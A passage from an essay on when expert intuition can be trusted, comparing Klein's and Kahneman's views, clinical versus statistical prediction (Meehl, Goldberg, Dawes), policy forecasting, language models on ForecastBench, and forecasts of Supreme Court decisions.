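Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making. According to *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008), a commander who recognises a situation knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. He then imagines carrying out that action in the building in front of him. If it would almost work, he adjusts it, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical action. He orders the first one that seems workable. The process combines intuitive recognition with deliberate imagining. Klein thinks recognition alone would be too risky, while a full analysis would let the fire get out of control.

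In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

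Klein and colleagues studied how commanders decide. They did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, though they came across some errors, so we can't use the study to estimate how often commanders are right. They relied on officers' memories, sometimes of fires more than five years earlier, and did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way. Chess provides better evidence that experienced people's first ideas tend to be good. Klein reports a 1995 experiment in which the first moves that came to players' minds were much better than chance would produce.

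### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept the definition given by Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters, that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to list the features that make it one. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned the nurses about particular cases, found the cues, and taught those cues to new nurses. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs in adults.

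If intuition is recognition, a person needs something to recognise and a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions for skilled intuition:

- **A sufficiently valid environment.** Validity is how stable the relations are between cues one can observe and what follows, including the results of one's own possible actions. A burning building probably shows early signs of collapse. Public information is unlikely to show where a share price will go next, because traders would already have acted on it.
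- **An adequate opportunity to learn the cues.** This means prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their bets pay off more often than other people's. Weaker cues take more practice to learn. Suppose an event normally happens half the time. In n cases, chance alone makes the observed share vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. If a cue raises the probability to 90%, the 40-point difference reaches twice that standard deviation after seven cases. If the cue raises it only to 60%, the 10-point difference takes 100 cases to do so. A poker player can see 100 hands in an evening, but few diplomats take part in 100 treaty negotiations.

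### Wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a setting wicked if its feedback is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a hospital physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them fell ill. The physician had plenty of practice and seemingly clear feedback, but he was spreading the disease he predicted.

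Less dramatic cases are common. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that managers learn how the people they hired turned out, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. A manager who favours graduates of famous universities therefore can't learn whether other candidates would have been just as good. A regulator who inspects only the chemical plants he distrusts would have the same problem. He would find violations at some of them and feel that his instincts were sound, but he wouldn't hear about spills at the plants he trusted.

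Accurate feedback can also be of little use if it comes from the wrong setting. A later paper, *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, which Brooker (2019) discusses in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. If an aide learns to count votes in a legislature with two disciplined parties, even excellent feedback there will teach her little about counting them in a legislature where five parties bargain over every bill.

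### Professions with and without real expertise

Psychologists had disagreed about experts partly because they had studied different kinds of work. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) wrote that decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. He sorted occupations into two lists by whether studies had found real expertise in them, and three occupations appeared on both.

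| Good performance | Both lists | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

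Most people in the left-hand column judge stable things that follow regular patterns, while most in the right-hand column have to predict what other people will do and often learn late or never whether they were right.

The occupations in the middle suggest that a profession is too broad to assess as a whole. An auditor may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others, and they think it is the rule. The tasks experts can and can't do may be closely related. Larrick and Feiler note that sports experts are good at estimating the margin by which one team will beat another, but can't predict which team will do better than that estimate.

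Fractionation may also explain why intelligence analysts appear in the right-hand column even though the Canadian analysts studied by Mandel and Barnes did so well on short-range forecasts. Kahneman and Klein think that analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but that feedback on their long-term failures is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. Success at short-term judgments can then make an analyst overconfident about long-term ones.

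### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of one about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading is only weakly related to later grades, so a good estimate would be much closer to the average student's. People have answered an easier question, how precocious Julie was, and converted that answer directly into a grade average. Kahneman describes many such substitutions, and they feel no different from recognition to the person making them.

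People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them very confident. An adviser who hears the same rumour from three colleagues will feel surer than if she had heard it from one, even if all three got it from the same official.

Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and structural engineers usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein associate such modesty with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Political advisers often work without any of these. Other people's confidence in an adviser isn't much of a guide to her judgment either. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said he and Kahneman agree that executives who reach high positions are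 good at making others trust their judgment, even when it has no strong basis. Before relying on an adviser's hunch, a minister should ask what the adviser could have learned it from and how often she found out that she was wrong.

### Whether long-range politics is unpredictable

Kahneman and Klein apply their conditions to politics and reach a bleak conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intuition becomes skilled only where there are valid cues.
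2. Tetlock's experts consistently failed to outdo untrained people at long-term political forecasts.
3. Therefore long-range political events are close to unpredictable.
4. Therefore intuitions about them are not skilled.

Kahneman and Klein call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible" and say that, like predictions of individual share prices, it has zero validity to a good approximation. To show why, they imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

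The paper overstates Tetlock's result, because the people his experts failed to beat were professionals from other fields, not untrained newspaper readers. Even stated correctly, his result does not show that the events were unpredictable. Experts might fail because no valid cues exist, or because they never had a proper chance to learn them. Larrick and Feiler treat these as separate obstacles and think political forecasters face both. Political outcomes arrive late, people disagree about what they mean, and many events have few close precedents. Tetlock's experts had also become practised at explaining away their failures. People in that position would forecast badly even if the events were fairly predictable.

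To tell the two explanations apart, we need a measure of predictability that doesn't depend on how well experts do. Psychologists in the tradition of Egon Brunswik use the accuracy that could be achieved by properly combining all the available cues. Tetlock's statistical models give a rough estimate of this. They did much better than even the best foxes, so valid cues existed for many of his questions about the next few years. Kahneman and Klein accept that formulas can exploit regularities too weak for people to learn, so the models' success shows that validity was above zero, but it may still have been low.

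There is less evidence about longer periods, but Tetlock's proliferation specialists beat generalists on forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Some long-range political events are easier to predict than others. The rise of a particular dictator may depend on accidents that nobody could foresee. By contrast, most of the people who will be drawing a pension in 25 years are already adults, so analysts can predict with some confidence which governments will face pressure over pensions.

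Kahneman and Klein's examples also count against treating politics as a single environment. Kahneman and Klein describe warfare and poker as highly valid but very uncertain environments, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success. War, like politics, involves adaptable opponents, hidden intentions and accidents. If a commander can learn which moves improve the odds, a party's chief negotiator may be able to as well. Warfare meets the condition about practice less well, since even a busy general fights few battles, though exercises might partly make up for this.

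The conclusion about intuition still holds in most cases, but for a different reason. Someone who has to wait twenty years for each answer gets feedback too slowly to learn the cues from her own experience, even if they exist. No method would help her if the events were truly unpredictable, but if the obstacle is poor feedback, she can study records of earlier cases, use a formula or practise on questions that are answered sooner, as the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments (whom Tetlock calls superforecasters) have done.

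The proliferation specialists remain a puzzle. Their forecasts were hurried enough to be close to intuitive, and they can't have had much feedback on earlier forecasts of that length. A possible explanation is what Larrick and Feiler call collective learning. Medical students start with knowledge from thousands of past studies and then refine it with patients. The specialists could likewise have learned from earlier nuclear programmes what a state needs before it can build a bomb. If so, other people's experience can provide some of the practice that Kahneman and Klein require. But a profession can also pass on errors, as physicians did for centuries with bloodletting.

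### A vote, a negotiation and a treaty

A legislative aide who senses that a bill will pass by four votes has valid cues, such as how members voted before, what they have promised colleagues and who faces a difficult election. The roll call soon shows whether she was right, and she sees hundreds of roll calls over several sessions. Her intuition about an ordinary vote deserves some trust, though it has to be more accurate than the rule that everyone votes with their party. Her feedback still has gaps, because party leaders often withdraw a bill they expect to lose, and she never learns whether the members she counted as opponents would have voted against it. She should also be wary when an issue splits the parties in a new way.

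A diplomat who senses that her counterpart has no more to concede is in a harder position. Negotiators try to conceal how much they would concede, and she discovers her mistake only if she asks for too much. Suppose the other side would accept a tariff cut of 20%, but she senses that 10% is the limit. She asks for 10%, gets it, and believes that she read him perfectly. If she had asked for 30%, he would have refused, and she would have learned that she was wrong. Larrick and Feiler report that this kind of lopsided feedback can give negotiators an inflated view of their own performance. She could even make her own prediction come true, as the typhoid doctor did, by treating a counterpart as hostile until he becomes so.

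Part of the diplomat's intuition may still be sound. Kahneman and Klein point out that anybody can hear tension in a familiar voice, and a diplomat who has dealt with the same man for ten years may notice at once that a clause worries him. She must judge separately whether he is bluffing or had a difficult call from his minister that morning, and she can seldom check that judgment afterwards.

An analyst who feels sure that a fisheries treaty will restore fish stocks within twenty years cannot show that either condition is met. She may retire before the outcome is known, and even if she learns it, she won't see what would have happened without the treaty. She may well be answering an easier question, such as whether the text is well drafted or whether she trusts the governments that signed it. She would do better to begin with the record of similar treaties. She may be skilled at predicting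 which states will ratify the treaty or file their first reports on time, but she shouldn't treat success at those tasks as evidence that her forecast for fish stocks is right.

### Problems with the two conditions

Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Collins, in *Expertise*, describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and others in which 72 business students made 20 bids for a company and saw the result each time. In the usual version of this problem, the company is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and accepts any bid that covers it. If a bid of $60 succeeds, the company is worth between $0 and $60 to the owner, or $30 on average. It is therefore worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Any bid above zero loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Only five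 students learned this. A third of successful bids make a profit, which may have encouraged the others to keep bidding.

Kahneman and Klein give no general figure for how much practice is adequate, so a defender of the conditions could explain any failure to learn, such as one after 20 noisy trials, by saying that there was too little practice. The conditions are more useful for ruling out claims to skill than for confirming them. To confirm skill, Larrick and Feiler require superior performance that can be reproduced. They reject reputation and good reasoning as substitutes, since an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without being right. Klein's field studies usually identified experts by their colleagues' opinion, which is safer among firefighters, who see each other's results, than among policy advisers.

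More regularity also doesn't always make experts more valuable. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* argues that experts' advantage over novices should be greatest on moderately structured problems, because novices can handle very orderly problems and experts have little to go on in very disorderly ones. In an experiment with a moderately ill-structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices and were more accurate. Treisman explained the nuclear forecasts in a similar way.

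Many policy decisions probably fall in this middle range, where Kahneman and Klein still disagree. In the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions don't have high validity but are far above the level at which intuition is worthless. He would treat a gut feeling as important data and then check it deliberately. Kahneman is more suspicious of intuition when a problem is unique or nearly so, and would postpone it until the decision-maker has gathered as much information as possible. Klein worries that methods for preventing errors can also prevent insights. Both like Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman guesses that it will usually improve a plan without causing anyone to abandon it.

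## Expert judgment against statistical formulas

Kahneman's distrust of professional intuition comes partly from a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, which he read in 1955 while serving in the Israeli army. Meehl asked whether a trained clinician who has studied a case predicts better than a simple formula applied to recorded facts about it.

Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining information. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after discussing them with colleagues. In actuarial prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

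A formula may depend on an expert to gather the information it combines. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded particular features of each one, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so the researcher could compare the ratings with survival times. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it badly. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

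### What the comparisons found

Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, mostly those of clinical psychologists, with the predictions of statistical formulas. The outcomes included academic success, reoffending and violence. Kahneman and Klein report that the formulas predicted better in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Meehl thought one reason was that clinicians neglected base rates when they discussed individual cases.

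*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 and the clinician in 8, while 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

Clinicians did at least as well as the formula in 73 of the 136 studies, so the results don't show that clinicians know little. But someone who had to choose a method in advance should have chosen the formula, which was almost eight times as likely to beat the clinicians as to do worse. Formulas are also usually cheaper to run.

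The studies covered outcomes such as throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts, for which researchers can collect hundreds of similar cases. Few political questions have that many. The closest political evidence comes from Tetlock's research, in which statistical models clearly beat even the best "foxes", his term for forecasters who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory.

### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

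The advantage of a formula built from past cases might come from its builder's knowledge of how those cases turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested formulas built without that knowledge. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell which of 861 patients were psychotic and which were neurotic from only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire.

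For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings. Although the resulting models contained no information about the patients' true diagnoses, they predicted those diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

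The gain was small. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31. An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work shows where the difference comes from:

judge's accuracy = mR + C√(1 − E²)√(1 − R²)

Here m is the accuracy of the judge's model, and R is how closely the judge's ratings follow that model. E is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses. C is how well the judge's departures from the model match what that sum fails to predict.

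For the typical psychologist, m was 0.31, R was 0.77, E was 0.46 and C was 0.08. The first term is 0.24, so departing from their own weights lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07. The second term adds back about 0.05, because some of the departures picked up real information in the profiles that a weighted sum missed. The psychologists still lost more through inconsistency than they gained from these insights. Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead people to judge the same case differently on different days.

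Averaging several people's judgments also reduces this noise. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical model's, and a model of the average rating did no better. However, this method requires 29 people to judge every case. The best single psychologist reached 0.39, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without knowing the diagnoses.

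### How little the weights matter

Goldberg's result suggests that the models succeed because they capture an expert's policy and apply it consistently. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. They chose only whether each factor counted for or against the outcome, and generated 10,000 random formulas for each task. They also put the factors on a common scale and gave each one the same weight. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

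| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights beat both. The models of the experts therefore succeeded mostly because they were consistent and used sensible factors, rather than because the experts were skilled at weighing those factors.

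Weights matter little because formulas with different weights rank cases in similar ways. Suppose one formula counts factor X twice as heavily as Y, and another does the reverse. If X and Y are unrelated, the two formulas' results still correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the results rises to about 0.93. Getting a factor's direction wrong does much more damage than getting its weight wrong.

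Calculating the best weights from data can make a formula worse when there are few cases, because the weights then fit chance patterns in the data. Dawes puts the minimum at 15 or 20 cases for each factor. A formula with five factors would therefore need 75 to 100 cases, so a policy analyst with only a dozen similar laws to learn from should weight the factors equally.

According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas have an advantage over experts where cues are weak, largely because they apply those cues consistently. Formulas also do much better in highly predictable settings, such as the operation of airport trains, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Experts have a better chance of matching formulas between these extremes.

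### When a person knows something the formula doesn't

Meehl himself supplied the best-known defence of human judgment. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the formula, because the broken leg settles the question and is too rare an event for the formula to include.

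Experts can justifiably overrule a formula when they know a decisive fact it omits, but this exception is easy to abuse. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses it in ten. If she picks the ten no better than chance, the formula was right in eight of them, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. If she finds ten cases that fit the exception and the formula was wrong in nine, accuracy rises to 88%. To break even, she has to pick cases in which the formula is wrong half the time, compared with a fifth of the time overall.

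The clinicians in Meehl's review often had facts the formulas lacked, so they could have noticed exceptions such as a broken leg, but their predictions were still usually less accurate than the formulas'. This is indirect evidence about overriding formulas, because the clinicians were making their own predictions, not deciding when to reject a formula's.

Bail decisions provide a more direct test, since many American judges see a defendant's risk score and may overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant facts it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. Some people can therefore tell when to overrule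 an algorithm, but a judge's belief that she can do so is poor evidence that she can.

Everyday experience won't correct that belief. A judge who jails a defendant with a low risk score never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. People also selectively remember a formula's mistakes. Dawes describes a hospital that stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though, as far as he knew, nobody had found a clinician who did better.

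Overriding a formula's prediction is easiest to defend when the override depends on a specific fact that someone else can check and that would change the prediction whatever else was true. The death of a bill's sponsor could qualify, but a feeling that "this one is different" does not.

### Which policy questions suit a formula

Kahneman and Klein list five requirements for building a usable formula: confidence in the list of factors, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete.

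| Requirement | Which chemical plants will have a serious spill next year? | Will a state ratify a treaty within five years? | Would licensing powerful AI models reduce serious accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known factors | Past spills, age of equipment, inspection results | Earlier ratifications, the government's majority | People disagree about what causes accidents |
| Measurable outcome | Mostly, though plants may hide spills | Yes, from public records | Only after people agree on what counts |
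| Similar cases | Many plants over many years | Many states and treaties | Very few |
| Worth the cost | Yes, if inspectors choose plants every year | For an office that follows many treaties | Doubtful for a single law |
| Stable conditions | Fairly stable | Until alliances or governments change | No, because the technology changes quickly |

The inspector's question is best suited to a formula. An inspectorate that relies on one must still check some plants at random to get feedback on the plants the formula doesn't flag.

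Court rulings and votes on bills are also numerous and well recorded, so researchers can build formulas for them. The licensing question concerns the effect of an action and fails nearly every requirement for building a formula, and a formula's consistency cannot make up for missing cases.

Even a good formula needs a supervisor who notices when conditions change. Kahneman and Klein warn that this supervision is difficult because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. For example, an analyst who used to follow treaty negotiations closely may stop reading news about them once a formula makes the forecasts.

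### A substitute for a formula

When nobody can build a proper formula, people can still judge each part of a question separately and combine the parts by a rule. Dawes gives the example of Denver in 1974, where the police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, which they said was better at stopping an attacker from firing back. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets.

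The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how each bullet performed. Policymakers gave three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion, without deciding which mattered most. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the psychologists proposed weighting the criteria equally. This method identified a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

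Although the weights were equal, avoiding injury in effect counted twice, because the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders almost coincided. All parties accepted the new bullet, but that doesn't prove it worked better on the street. The exercise did show that much of the dispute came from treating effectiveness and harm as a single scale, when by the experts' ratings one bullet could do better on both.

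An analyst can use a similar method to forecast, for example, whether a new regulator will begin enforcing spill rules by its legal deadline. Suppose she finds that 40% of comparable regulators started on time. Before looking closely at this one, she chooses four factors and decides that each will raise her estimate by 10 percentage points, lower it by 10, or leave it unchanged.

| Factor | Finding | Change |
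|---|---|---|
| Budget | Parliament has approved it | +10 |
| Staff | The regulator has hired a third of its inspectors | −10 |
| Reporting system | Still unfinished | −10 |
| Industry | Some firms object and others cooperate | 0 |

Her estimate is 30%. She should score each factor before moving to the next, so that one bad impression doesn't affect all four. Two or three colleagues could score the factors independently and average the results, which would remove some of the noise Goldberg found.

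She then learns that a court has suspended the rules until after the deadline. She lowers her estimate to 5%, but keeps the original 30% on file and writes down why she changed it. If the regulator misses the deadline, the squared error is 0.0025 for her revised estimate and 0.09 for the original. If the regulator starts on time, the errors are 0.9025 and 0.49. After a few dozen overrides, she can compare the average errors of the revised and original estimates to see whether overriding helps.

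The evidence for this scoring method is indirect. Dawes's results support using fixed factors and equal weights, and Kahneman and Klein agree that semi-formal methods have potential, though their example is the premortem. The 10-point steps are arbitrary, and an analyst should adjust them once she has enough scored forecasts.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are another way to combine information. They can read the news and produce a probability for a question that no statistician has studied. The main test of their accuracy is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions concern events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted, so a model cannot look up the answers. The questions come from prediction markets and regularly updated data series.

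Large language models have steadily improved at forecasting. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017, about a year of progress, and projected parity for November 2026. Superforecasters had expected to stay ahead longer. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI to beat their score by 2028.

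In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to compare people and models on different questions and adjust statistically for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The margins of error also overlap substantially, which fits parity better than a lead for the models. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

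Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that constantly improving AI systems are competing with a fixed human score. Good Judgment is a superforecasting company and has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the basic problem. Earlier in the year, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results in March, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved. On market questions, it reported a score of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

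On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, so someone who copies it will score well without adding anything. In the pseudonymous post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the prices they had received. As of 11 August 2026, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median and one AI system came close.

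Simple baselines are also hard to beat in AI forecasting. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tested several leading AI methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a baseline that used no language model, only the crowd's estimate for market questions and past frequencies for the others. Only the method introduced in the paper beat this baseline significantly. In tests on past questions, a model's search results may also reveal the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem and small samples as reasons to doubt the claims of parity it reviewed.

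Data from Metaculus point to a somewhat larger human lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated the data to July 2026 and projected a score of about 31 for the best AI systems and 36 for the top professional forecasters, where higher is better. The AI projection assumes that the software built around the underlying model adds the equivalent of nine months of progress.

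Despite these disputes, language models are now close enough to the best human forecasters that an adviser who predicts events should have to show she can improve on a model's forecast as well as on the base rate. A model gives an office a cheap forecast even when nobody has listed the relevant factors or assembled a body of cases, both of which a statistical formula needs. The adviser probably has the best chance of improving on that forecast when she knows something the model can't find, such as a minister's private decision to withdraw a bill. ForecastBench's questions are about events, so its scores are much weaker evidence of how well a model predicts the effects of a policy.

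## Insiders against models in predicting courts and legislatures

A policy insider should have the best chance of beating a formula on a narrow question about an institution, such as how a court will rule or whether a bill will pass. A few people decide the outcome under fixed rules, and the result is known within months. Such questions nearly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. If insiders struggle even on these questions, their hunches about broader ones probably deserve less trust.

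### Legal experts against classification trees

*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts for the cases that the US Supreme Court heard in the term beginning in October 2002. Both predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers.

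Martin, Quinn and colleagues explain in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004), a shorter account by the same team, that the model used only six facts about each case: the region it came from, its subject, the type of party appealing, the type of party responding, whether the lower court had ruled in a liberal or conservative direction, and whether the appeal challenged a law or practice as unconstitutional. The researchers used 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices to build 11 classification trees, each a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction. Two trees checked whether the justices were likely to be unanimous. If those didn't give a clear answer, the other nine each predicted one justice's vote.

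The decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor predicted that she would vote to reverse whenever the lower court's decision was liberal. That term the Court heard two challenges to affirmative action in university admissions, one about a law school and the other about undergraduates. The cases were identical on the six facts the model used, so it predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. It was right about the undergraduates and wrong about the law school. The six facts did not capture the differences between the two admissions programmes, which a lawyer could at least have seen by reading the files.

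The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate attorneys, and 38 of them had clerked for Supreme Court justices. Each predicted cases in their own field without conferring, but could consult anything they liked.

| | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes predicted correctly | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Individual votes predicted correctly | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The table counts each expert's prediction separately. When the researchers took the experts' majority view on each case and left out seven ties, the experts' accuracy rose to 65.6%. The remaining gap between the experts and the model could be due to chance, since the study covered only 68 cases in one term. The study is therefore better evidence that the experts failed to beat a crude model than that the model was much better.

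The experts predicted individual votes slightly better than the model but case outcomes worse, because some votes matter more than others. If the Court reverses a decision by five votes to four, a forecaster who gets eight votes right but misjudges the deciding one will predict the wrong outcome. Another may get only seven right and still predict the outcome, if the two errors cancel. The experts were best at predicting the most ideological justices and worst at predicting O'Connor, who was often the deciding vote. The model predicted her votes much more accurately.

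The experts had an advantage in the eight "judicial power" cases, which mostly concerned narrow points of procedure, while the model did particularly well on economic cases. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, the question was whether a defendant could move a case from state to federal court when the statute let either court hear it. All three experts correctly predicted that the justices would unanimously affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. Eight cases are few, but the experts' advantage makes sense because the wording of a statute can settle a technical case, and the model's inputs did not include that wording.

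Most experts rated the region a case came from and the identities of the two parties as unimportant, though these were three of the model's six facts. They gave more weight to the Court's earlier opinions. Martin and colleagues suggest that lawyers learn to concentrate on a few leading cases, whereas the model counted all 628 equally. The psychologists in Goldberg's study also had useful information and combined it inconsistently.

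The study lacks a simple baseline. In recent decades the Court has reversed more decisions than it has affirmed, so predicting "reverse" every time might well have matched the experts' 59% accuracy. The experts also gave no probabilities, so their calibration is unknown.

### Later models and larger crowds

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) presents a model designed to work even as the Court's membership changes. It averages the predictions of many classification trees and learns from each justice's past votes. Across 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of justices' votes, using only information available before each decision.

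A rule of always predicting that the Court would affirm would have been right in about 60% of these cases. But the Court's habits changed over two centuries, so a good baseline has to change too. Over the past hundred years, the model beat a baseline tuned with hindsight by nearly 5%. Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from patterns that a much simpler rule could capture.

Human forecasters have also improved. In 2009 the law professor Josh Blackman founded FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court. In an early season, about 30 members made predictions in more than three-quarters of the cases, and they got 64.7% right. About half of them answered Blackman's questions about their backgrounds, and only one of those had argued before the Court. Blackman's *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* compares the league's combined forecast with those of a leading specialist from the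 website SCOTUSblog on 14 cases. The league was right on 11 and the specialist on nine. A difference of two cases is weak evidence, but the specialist's credentials gave no visible advantage. The best players have reached 85%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). Blackman selected them from thousands after the results were known, so luck probably accounts for part of that figure.

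In the term that began in October 2024, the league's aggregate forecasts were right on 76% of cases and 80% of votes. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on about fifteen years of lower-court decisions, briefs and argument transcripts, and tested it on the same term. The model was right on 82% of cases and 74% of votes. The Court now decides 50 to 60 argued cases a term, so the model's lead on cases comes to three or four decisions. Stiglitz advises caution about such a small sample.

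The rise from 59% to 76% doesn't mean that legal experts have become more skilled, because the league pools many people's forecasts, the Court has different members, and players can wait until after oral argument. The wait matters, since Stiglitz trained his model with and without argument transcripts and found that the transcripts clearly improved its predictions. They helped a great deal with Justices Jackson and Sotomayor but hardly at all with Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. A court-watcher who reads a great deal into Alito's questions may therefore become more confident without predicting his votes any better.

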